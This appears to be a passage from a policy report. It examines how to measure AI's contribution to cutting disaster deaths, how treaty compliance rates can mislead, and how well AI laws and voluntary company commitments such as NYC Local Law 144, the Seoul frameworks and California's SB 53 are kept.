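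Better warnings are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because they do little for people in a building that collapses in an earthquake. If they did explain it, a country that moved from the weaker group to the stronger one would cut its disaster deaths by 84 per cent (1 − 1/6.1). But if 30 per cent of deaths come from forecastable hazards, as assumed above, even perfect warnings could cut deaths by only 30 per cent, a factor of about 1.4 (1/0.7).

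Countries with good warning systems differ from others in many ways that also affect survival. They tend to be richer, with stronger buildings, better roads and more hospitals. UNDRR reports that most countries with warning systems also have strategies for reducing disaster risk, and that countries with more advanced strategies have more comprehensive warning systems. A lower death rate could therefore come from the warning systems or from the strategies.

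Countries with good warning systems can have much lower disaster mortality than other countries even if the warnings have no effect. Suppose rich countries lose 0.5 people per 100,000 to disasters and poor countries lose 5, with or without warnings. If 90 per cent of the people in the group with good systems live in rich countries, that group's death rate is 0.95 per 100,000. If only 10 per cent of the people in the other group do, its rate is 4.55, nearly five times as high.

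Comparisons between households have a similar problem. *Early warnings coverage determinants reception and benefits*, which uses survey data, finds that people in disaster areas who received a warning had significantly lower casualty rates, but also that receiving one depends on people's social and economic position, where they live and whether they have digital devices. Someone with a phone and a solid house on high ground is more likely to get a warning, but would also be more likely to survive without one.

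Disaster warnings very likely do save some lives. In July 2025 the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first messages within ten minutes of a huge earthquake near Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, and Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people. In the Galápagos, officials moved more than 2,300 people hours before waves of about 1.3 metres arrived. But we can't tell from the number of people evacuated how many would have died had they stayed, and Global Issues doesn't mention AI in either case.

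People probably keep repeating the sixfold figure because it is short and nobody has a better one. PreventionWeb's *Are we stating the facts?* describes how organisations drop the caveats from early warning statistics as they repeat them. One example is the claim that warning systems return more than ten times their cost. Press releases credited it to a 2019 report that had taken the number from elsewhere.

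### How to isolate AI's share

Researchers could not detect 600 saved lives in the world total, because the standard error of a ten-year average is about 33,000 deaths a year, or 55 times as many. They would have to compare places, or forecasts, that differ in their use of AI and in as little else as possible.

A randomised trial could measure the AI model's contribution by giving two groups of villages the same phones, volunteers and wording, with the only difference being whether warnings were based on the AI model or the older one. A trial with four groups, like the four rows of the table above, could vary the forecast and the volunteers separately and show how much each adds to the other.

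Disaster deaths are rare, even in places that flood often. The 319 panchayats in the Bihar trial have about 3.6 million people. If floods killed one person in 100,000 there each year, an assumed rate, each half of the trial would have about 18 flood deaths a year. The 5,000 surveyed households, with perhaps 25,000 people, would have one death every four years. A survey of that size could not show whether warnings had reduced flood deaths.

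Researchers would need about 1,500 deaths in a trial's comparison group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall. At 18 deaths a year, that would take more than 80 years. A trial with 38 million people, the number who received the monsoon forecasts, would take about eight years. The true figures would be higher because floods kill people in clusters, and clustered deaths provide less information than the same number of separate deaths.

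Governments may also refuse to give half the population a forecast they believe is worse. A staggered roll-out avoids this problem when they can't reach everyone at once anyway. Suppose one district gets AI warnings in 2027 and a similar one has to wait until 2029. If yearly deaths fall from 50 to 30 in the first district, and from 50 to 40 in the second before its warnings start, the AI warnings get credit for 10 of the first district's 20 fewer deaths a year. The rest of the fall would presumably have happened without them, perhaps because of milder weather or better roads.

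This works only if the two districts would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is more likely if officials choose the order at random. India's forecast messages went to 8.6 million farmers in five states in a 2024 pilot and then to 13 states in 2025. Comparing the first states with those added later would be fair only if the two groups were otherwise alike. The 2024 messages also included conventional rainfall forecasts, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of AI. No published study appears to have used a randomised or staggered roll-out to measure the effect of AI forecasts on disaster deaths.

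Comparing an AI forecast with the older forecast for the same event is much easier. Researchers can run both models on hundreds of past storms, and because both models forecast the same storms, differences between countries don't matter. Researchers need to give both models the same starting data, however. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026) tests six AI models against the US government's physics model on extreme weather from 2022 to 2025. The AI models start from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made afterwards, while the physics model starts from its own estimate made at the time. Any gap between them could come partly from the starting data.

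Comparing an AI model's forecasts of past disasters with a physics model's shows only how much the forecasts improved. If the AI model predicts a cyclone's landfall 12 hours earlier, researchers still have to estimate whether officials would have ordered an evacuation earlier and how many more people would have left. The best approach may be to combine methods, using past events to measure the gain in accuracy and trials to measure how people respond to earlier or more accurate warnings. The estimate of lives saved would then come from a model, but researchers could test most of its parts.

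Weather services are also beginning to blend AI and physics models, so the older, physics-only forecast is becoming harder to find for comparison. AI's contribution to a blended forecast is how much worse the forecast would be without its AI part. Some of the credit for that contribution belongs to physics models, because most AI weather models were trained on reconstructions of past weather, such as ERA5, which scientists produce with a physics model.

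### AI and its governance

Even if AI can be credited with saving lives, crediting AI governance requires a second comparison, between a world that uses AI under certain rules and one that uses it without them.

Suppose disasters would kill 40,000 people a year without AI forecasts, 39,600 with unregulated AI forecasts and 39,400 with regulated ones. Regulated AI forecasts would then save 600 lives a year, but only 200 of those because of the rules, or 0.5 per cent of disaster deaths. A regulator judged on whether disaster deaths halved would be held responsible for a fall of 20,000, which is 100 times the fall its rules caused.

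Much of what makes forecasts useful, such as volunteers with loudspeakers, weather stations and cheap text messages, belongs to disaster policy rather than AI governance. These measures would save lives whichever kind of model produced the forecast. AI governance could contribute by requiring tests on rare events, setting standards for comparing models or making weather services keep a physics model as a backup.

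India's monsoon programme is a small example of such governance. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, the agriculture ministry worked with an international team that compared the available models before the ministry chose a forecast. The effect of that check is the difference between the forecast the ministry chose and the one it would have used otherwise. If it would have picked the same model anyway, the check added confidence but did not make the forecast more accurate, however well it performed.

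Rules can also lead to deaths by delaying a useful system. In the example above, suppose the rules consist of a six-month safety review. AI forecasts would have saved 400 lives a year without the review, so the delay leads to 200 deaths. The reviewed system then saves 200 more lives a year than the unreviewed one would have, which makes up for the delay after a year of use. If it saved only 50 more lives a year, that would take four years.

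## What would more than 90 per cent compliance with a treaty mean?

Governments largely control whether they comply with a treaty. They have less control over whether they meet targets for wars and disaster deaths. An earthquake, for example, can make them miss a target for disaster deaths however well officials do their jobs. Because AI has almost no treaties yet, the evidence has to come from older treaties on weapons, trade, finance and the environment. In those fields, a treaty with 90 per cent compliance may work well, change nothing, or have a member that is secretly breaking its most important rule.

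### Four ways to count

Suppose 20 countries join a treaty that bans a type of weapon. Each country has 50 duties, such as filing reports, admitting inspectors and, above all, having none of the weapons. One country keeps its weapons but fulfils its other 49 duties, and the other 19 countries fulfil all of theirs. The members have then fulfilled 999 of their 1,000 duties, which is 99.9 per cent compliance.

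| What counts | Result | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | Members keep 999 of 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Parties | 19 of 20 countries keep every duty | 95% |
| Inspections | Inspectors visit 25 sites and find banned weapons at three, all in the same country | 88% |
| Harm | The country in breach holds 40 per cent of the original weapons, and the others have destroyed theirs | 60% |

With this breach, compliance meets a target of more than 90 per cent on only the first two counts. The order can also reverse. If nobody has any weapons but all 20 countries file their annual report a month late, compliance is 98 per cent by duty, zero by party and 100 per cent by harm.

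The inspection figure also depends on how inspectors choose their sites. If they go where they suspect a violation, they will find more violations than random visits would, and compliance will look worse than it is. Weighting by harm is the best guide to how dangerous the situation is, but it requires knowing how many weapons the violator has, which the violator will try to hide.

### Do states usually keep their promises?

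The American legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that nearly all countries respect nearly all principles of international law and "almost all of their obligations almost all of ...". Lawyers and diplomats often repeat this. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) observe that nobody seems to have offered statistical evidence for it, and they doubt that anyone could. They ask how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Iraq's compliance is 60 per cent if we count those five borders, but almost 100 per cent if we count the days on which it did not launch an invasion.

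Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes think the opposite claim, that states break their word whenever it suits them, is just as impossible to test. Their working assumption is that states generally tend to comply, for several reasons. Following an agreed rule saves officials from weighing the pros and cons again each time. Countries need not join treaties that harm their interests, and they negotiate for years to protect those interests. Officials also tend to feel bound by law, and governments would hardly word treaties so carefully if they expected everyone to ignore them.

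Chayes and Chayes argue that most breaches are not deliberate. Sometimes the wording is unclear, or a government lacks the money, staff or expertise to do what it promised. By 1991, only about half the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, had fully met its requirement to report their use of chemicals called CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help. Change also takes time, so a count in a treaty's early years can be misleading.

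A government may also have to control people who did not sign the treaty. When a country promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent, power companies and drivers must emit less. The government can pass every law the treaty requires and still miss the target. Anyone measuring compliance then has to decide whether it means passing the laws or cutting the pollution.

These explanations do not fit every case. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a European agreement on air pollution, had clear wording and gave its members enough time, and countries with more political capacity were no more likely to comply. Some breaches are deliberate. The Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, although its 1972 missile defence treaty with the United States allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of the country. After years of denial, Soviet leaders admitted the breach and agreed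 to remove the radar.

The United States never seriously considered leaving that treaty, because neither side had built the missile defences it was mainly meant to prevent. Chayes and Chayes conclude that a treaty needs an "acceptable" level of compliance, not perfect compliance, much as the police tolerate driving slightly above the speed limit. The acceptable level depends on the treaty and changes over time.

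There is good reason not to apply one percentage to all treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, so compliance of more than 90 per cent by party would allow up to 18 of them to build nuclear weapons in breach of it, twice as many countries as have them today. For annual reports on CFCs, 90 per cent compliance would have been a great improvement.

### High compliance with an easy treaty

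In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with treaties but dispute what this proves. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at concerts, finds as few as in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise choose treaties they know they can keep.

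To allow for this, Downs and colleagues propose looking at a treaty's "depth", how much it changes states' behaviour compared with having no treaty. Suppose ten countries each emit 100 units of a pollutant, and each country's emissions would fall to 95 without a treaty. The table compares a shallow treaty with a deep one.

| | Limit of 95 | Limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | All ten countries emit 95 | Five emit 60 and five emit 75 |
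| Compliance by party | 100% | 50% |
| Average emissions | 95 | 67.5 |
| Reduction due to the treaty | 0 | 27.5 |

The shallow treaty meets the compliance target but achieves nothing, while the deep one misses the target badly but cuts pollution by 29 per cent compared with having no treaty. Compliance is how well behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness is how much the rule changes behaviour or results. Even a rule that everyone obeys can be too weak for the problem. Chayes and Chayes mention that the number of whales crashed because the whaling convention's quotas were too high, even though its members kept fully to them.

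Some of the best examples of shallow agreements are in arms control. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles at roughly what each side already had or was building. Its successor, SALT II, required some cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so both countries could comply fully and still build many more weapons.

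Downs and colleagues also explain why deeper treaties should be harder to enforce. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut them, but each can gain more for a while by cheating, and the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the agreed cut gets larger. The threat of suspending cooperation for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but if the cut is more than about 37 per cent, even the threat of ending cooperation permanently is not enough. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern would explain why governments that cannot punish cheating often settle for modest promises.

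The theory is hard to test because a treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it. If states keep an ambitious treaty without any threat of punishment, a critic can always reply that they would have done the same anyway. Downs and colleagues make a similar argument about the deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War, which they attribute partly to the collapse of the Soviet system. They may be right, but defenders of the theory could use the same argument to dismiss almost any counterexample.

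They also considered the Montreal Protocol shallow, citing research that found most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. The protocol's later history partly counts against their view. Governments first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it completely. They also agreed to help poorer members pay for the change, which fits the Chayes view of noncompliance better. But the protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it, so its success does not show that a deep treaty can succeed without penalties.

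### Do treaties change states or select them?

The most extensive statistical argument about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between countries and reported that those bound by Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

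Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed her data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26 per cent), so their compliance rate was 74 per cent. Non-signatories imposed restrictions in 1,326 of 1,746 (76 per cent), a raw gap of 50 percentage points.

Countries made much of the change before they signed. Among those that accepted Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over about four years before they accepted it. The IMF generally encouraged countries to sign only once they had removed most of their restrictions. Jana von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If the people who take it differ from those who don't, their health afterwards does not show whether it works.

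She therefore used a model that also accounts for differences that can't be measured directly, such as how committed a government is to open markets. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, signing Article VIII made new restrictions 13 percentage points less likely. From the second year, the effect almost disappeared. She concluded that signing mainly screens countries, because the effort of qualifying keeps out those that do not intend to comply.

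Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that the consequences of breaking a treaty will deter governments that expect to break it from signing, and can also restrain those that sign when they are later tempted to break it. The treaty may even cause some of the improvement before signing, if governments are preparing to join. Simmons and Hopkins also argue that von Stein's model contains a variable that identifies signatories almost perfectly, which makes its estimates unreliable.

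They tried to match each new signatory with a country that had not signed but had the same recent record of restrictions and similar signs of a commitment to open markets, such as freedom to move capital abroad. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 new signatories had a suitable match. In the year after signing, Article VIII reduced the chance of restrictions by 24.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

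That range is wide enough to include both von Stein's 13 points and Simmons's original 27. Matching also cannot remove differences that nobody measured, and about a third of the new signatories were left out of the comparison because no similar country existed. In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) re-examined the dispute using a method that allows for unmeasured differences but makes less rigid assumptions than von Stein's. They found that Article VIII screened countries, as von Stein had argued, but also restrained them, as Simmons had argued, though the effect was smaller and lasted longer than Simmons had first estimated.

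Researchers have studied one article of one treaty for 18 years, using thousands of observations, and the treaty could still account for anywhere from a small part to about half of the 50-point gap. A new treaty with 20 members and five years of data would provide far less evidence.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the broadest study of this question, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties. It then combined the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical method for drawing one estimate from many studies.

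Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary from the research group behind the study, reports that trade and finance was the only one of six fields in which treaties consistently had the effects governments intended. The group found no such pattern for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs or security. Article VIII is part of a finance treaty, so the evidence that it restrains governments comes from the field where treaties work best.

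The study gives some support to both sides of the compliance debate. Enforcement mechanisms, such as sanctions, were the only feature that drafters control that seemed likely to make treaties in the weaker fields more effective, as Downs and colleagues would expect. In a brief, Poirier and Hoffman report that complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules were not associated with better results. This counts against Chayes and Chayes, who recommend openness and better ways to settle disputes.

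But when treaties did work, they seemed to work more through persuasion and shared norms than through slow legal processes, which is closer to the Chayes view. Hoffman reports that ratification had much smaller effects and that a treaty's entry into force had none. If so, a compliance rate measured from the day a treaty becomes binding may miss most of the change the treaty causes.

York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful effects of any treaty, including worse human rights practices. The reason is not obvious, but some governments may use ratification to deflect criticism. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child deaths and vaccination, notes that some states ratify human rights treaties with no intention of keeping them. It also cites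 an analysis by Simmons that found a weak benefit for one type of vaccination and no significant effect on another, so the treaty's measured effect depends on the outcome and the method.

The general finding also has limits. More than 250,000 treaties exist, but the team could assess only those that someone had already studied. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on environmental treaties, greatly overstates the project's coverage by describing it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements. Researchers tend to study large, well-known treaties, which may differ from agreements on, say, air routes between two countries. A field whose treaties perform poorly on average can also include a great success, such as the Montreal Protocol.

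### What four records leave out

Some of the best-known treaties have records that look excellent by one count and much worse by another.

| Treaty | Favourable measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances phased out | New emissions of CFC-11 after 2012 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No violation established by the treaty's own procedures | A huge secret Soviet programme |
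| Chemical Weapons Convention | 100 per cent of declared stockpiles destroyed | Later attacks with sarin and chlorine |
| World Trade Organization agreements | Perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of adverse rulings obeyed | Barriers that nobody challenged, and long delays |

The 98 per cent figure for the Montreal Protocol comes from *Lessons for COP30*. Countries were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010, and they reported production at or close to zero. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues used air samples from around the world to show that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. A year later, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

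How much this damages the protocol's record is debatable. The extra emissions were about 4 per cent of the late-1980s peak of roughly 350,000 tonnes a year, so compliance weighted by harm stayed high. If compliance is counted by party, one violator among almost 200 members still leaves it above 99 per cent. But the violation did not appear in the countries' own reports. Scientists found it because CFC-11 mixes into the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it.

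Biological weapons leave no such trace. The Soviet Union helped to create the convention that banned them, which took effect in 1975, but secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Defectors later described the programme, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992. The convention had roughly 100 members in the mid-1980s, so as many as 99 per cent of them could have been complying while the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

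The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors. By July 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes. International investigators concluded that its air force later used sarin and chlorine, including in a 2018 attack on Douma that killed 43 people. A count of declared weapons omits any that a government fails to declare, as well as chlorine, which is legal to own because industry needs it but illegal to use as a weapon.

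*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* compares treaty systems and explains that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) enforce its rules by bringing claims against each other. Estimates of how often the losing side eventually complies usually fall between 80 and 90 per cent. These estimates cover only disputes that a government thought worth pursuing and that ended in a ruling against the other side. A small country might not challenge a trade barrier put up by its largest customer. Compliance can also take many years. The European Union kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing a case in 1998 and accepted American tariffs on its exports instead.

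A change of procedure can alter this rate even if nobody's behaviour changes. Under the WTO's predecessor, as Downs and colleagues explain, a country that lost a case could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. The WTO made the adoption of rulings almost automatic in 1995. But since December 2019 its appeals body has been unable to hear new cases, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses can now keep a ruling from taking legal force by appealing it. A count that includes only binding rulings leaves such disputes out of the denominator, so the compliance rate may rise.

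### Correcting for missed violations

Part of the difference between these records comes from how well anyone can detect a breach. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points out that treaties vary enormously in how they gather information. The nuclear non-proliferation system, for example, has routine and special inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A compliance rate of 92 per cent therefore means different things under different treaties.

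If the quality of the monitoring is known, a formula from medical testing can correct the rate. Sensitivity is the share of violators that the monitor finds. Specificity is the share of compliant parties that it correctly clears, so a specificity of 0.98 means that it wrongly accuses 2 per cent of them. If v is the true violation rate, the parties found in breach consist of real violators and false alarms:

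observed rate = sensitivity × v + (1 − specificity) × (1 − v)

Solving for v gives:

true violation rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a monitor finds 8 per cent of parties in breach, with a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.5. The true violation rate is (0.08 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.48, or 12.5 per cent. The monitor's findings suggest 92 per cent compliance, but true compliance is 87.5 per cent, so the treaty misses a target of more than 90 per cent.

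If the same example has 400 factories, 50 of them break the rules. The monitor catches 25 of the 50 and wrongly accuses 7 of the 350 that comply. It reports 32 violators, which is 8 per cent of the 400.

With the observed rate and the specificity unchanged, the result depends heavily on sensitivity:

| Share of violators that the monitor finds | True compliance |
|---|---|
| 100% | 94% |
| 80% | 92% |
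| 62% | 90% |
| 50% | 87.5% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 10% | 25% |

An observed rate of 92 per cent therefore shows that the target has been met only if the monitor finds more than 62 per cent of violators. If the monitor found only half of violators and raised no false alarms, true compliance would be 84 per cent. If it wrongly accused 8 per cent of compliant parties, true compliance could be 100 per cent, because false alarms alone could explain every reported breach.

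The correction also magnifies chance errors. If the 8 per cent comes from random inspections of 100 sites, the 95 per cent range for true compliance runs from about 76 to 99 per cent, even if the sensitivity and specificity are exactly right. If a monitor is no more likely to accuse a violator than a compliant party, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. Monitoring of biological weapons was roughly in this position in the 1980s, when the absence of proven violations was almost no guide to the number of actual violations.

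Sensitivity is the hardest number to obtain, because nobody knows how many violations went undetected. It can be estimated by comparing two independent monitors. Suppose inspectors identify 10 violators and satellite analysts identify 8, with 4 on both lists. The inspectors found 4 of the analysts' 8, which suggests that the inspectors' sensitivity is 50 per cent and that there are about 20 violators in total. But a government that hides a site well from inspectors will probably hide it from satellites too. The lists will then overlap more than they would by chance, and the method will overestimate both monitors' sensitivity.

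Changing a rule is sometimes easier than improving the monitoring. From 1954, governments tried to reduce oil pollution by limiting how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. According to Chayes and Chayes, dissatisfaction with the results lasted for decades because nobody could easily check what a captain did far from land. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never mixed with oil. The tanks were expensive, but port officials could see whether a ship had them. Compliance came close to 100 per cent, and the new ships discharged almost no oil.

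## How well are existing AI rules and promises kept?

Compliance with AI rules is rarely as visible as compliance with the tanker rule, which a port official could check by looking at a ship. Most AI rules are also too new to have much of a record. The best compliance data come from one city's law on hiring software and from attempts to score companies on their promises. There are no data on compliance with AI treaties, because no treaty devoted to AI is in force.

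### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy had no ratifications in March 2026. The European Union ratified it on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In October, a Dutch government register, Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still listed the EU as the only one of 21 signatories that had ratified it.

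The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. According to the Council of Europe, it takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month period after the fifth ratification. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including three member states. Even if all four did so in mid-December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027. Until it takes effect, a compliance rate cannot be calculated because the convention has no binding obligations to count.

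Once the convention is in force, its members' duties will differ, because each government can choose how to deal with risks from private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Anyone measuring compliance might therefore have to judge Norway and Ukraine by different standards even when companies in both countries do the same thing. The convention also excludes national defence, so a measure of compliance would not cover military AI.

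Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than a decade (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). In November 2026 a UN conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The countries agreed to keep talking but did not decide whether any future measures would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

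### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It covers employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year they must have an independent auditor check whether the software's results differ by sex, race or ethnicity. They must post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates that they use the software.

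For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, which applies only if software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Software does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, and two that use identical software can reach different answers.

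An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have completed an audit and hidden it. A missing notice is just as ambiguous, because employers may send notices to candidates by email or post. The study calls this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law.

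The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covers, which nobody knows.

| Employers the law covers | Share that posted an audit |
|---|---|
| 19 | 95% |
| 40 | 45% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 391 | 5% |

The employers would meet a target of more than 90 per cent only if the law covered at most 19 of them. This seems unlikely, since surveys suggest that AI hiring software is widespread, but the law's narrow definition makes it hard to rule out. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later found more audits, 116 from the law's first 16 months, but the compliance rate still can't be calculated without knowing how many employers the law covers.

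The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If software advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8.

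Employers with worse results have a good reason not to publish them, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the fine for a violation. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so every employer could comply fully while using software that strongly favours men.

### Two counts of the same 32 employers

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

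If each of the 17 problems was a real violation by a different company, compliance was 47 per cent, not the 97 per cent implied by the city agency's count. The agency would then have found only one of the 17 violators, or about 6 per cent. The true gap could be smaller, because one company can have several problems and the auditors called them only potential violations. But the agency's count still deserves little trust, because the agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

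The agency also relied on complaints to find violators. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints when it was published. As with the welfare appeals, this is weak evidence of good behaviour, because candidates may not know that an employer is using the software. Some complaints may also never have reached the agency, as happened with 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline.

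The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. If its inspections improve, the official compliance rate will probably fall at first, even if employers are complying more than before. A city that had promised 90 per cent compliance would therefore have a reason not to improve its inspections.

### Promises to the White House

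The list of companies that have made promises about AI is public, which avoids one of New York's problems. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score all 16 companies that had made the commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent.

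The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent. A zero means that a company published nothing that earned a point, not that its security is poor, and a company may have good reasons to keep some security details private. Because the score reflects what companies disclose, a company could also raise it by publishing more without changing how it protects its weights. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

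### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework explains what level of risk from its most advanced models a company would consider intolerable and how the company would stay below that level. Four more companies joined later.

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, or 60 per cent of the 20 signatories. Some of the other eight might argue that none of their models is advanced enough to need a framework. Excluding those companies would raise the rate.

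In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52 per cent. The companies never promised to meet these criteria, so a low score does not mean that a promise was broken. The scores do suggest that a company can keep its promise to publish a framework by publishing a weak one.

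It is harder to tell whether a company has broken one of the vaguer Seoul commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking one by the way it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Google had published no detailed information about the model's safety tests for more than a month after the release. It told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Both accounts of the facts could be true. The two sides disagreed about how soon and how fully a company must publish its test results, which the commitments do not specify.

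### California's SB 53 and the EU code

California turned part of this promise into law. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Because each company writes its own framework, the same conduct can be illegal for one company and legal for another. A company can therefore make compliance easier by writing a vague or undemanding framework.

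The first prominent accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, which it did not think this model could do. A scorer would have to choose between OpenAI's reading and the watchdog's to decide whether the company had fully complied or had broken one of the framework's most important rules.

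From 2027, California's emergency services office is to publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it receives, without naming the companies. The summary will show how many incidents companies reported, but we won't know what share of all incidents that is unless someone independently finds the unreported ones.

In Europe, the nearest equivalent is a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with parts of the AI Act. Most large Western developers signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

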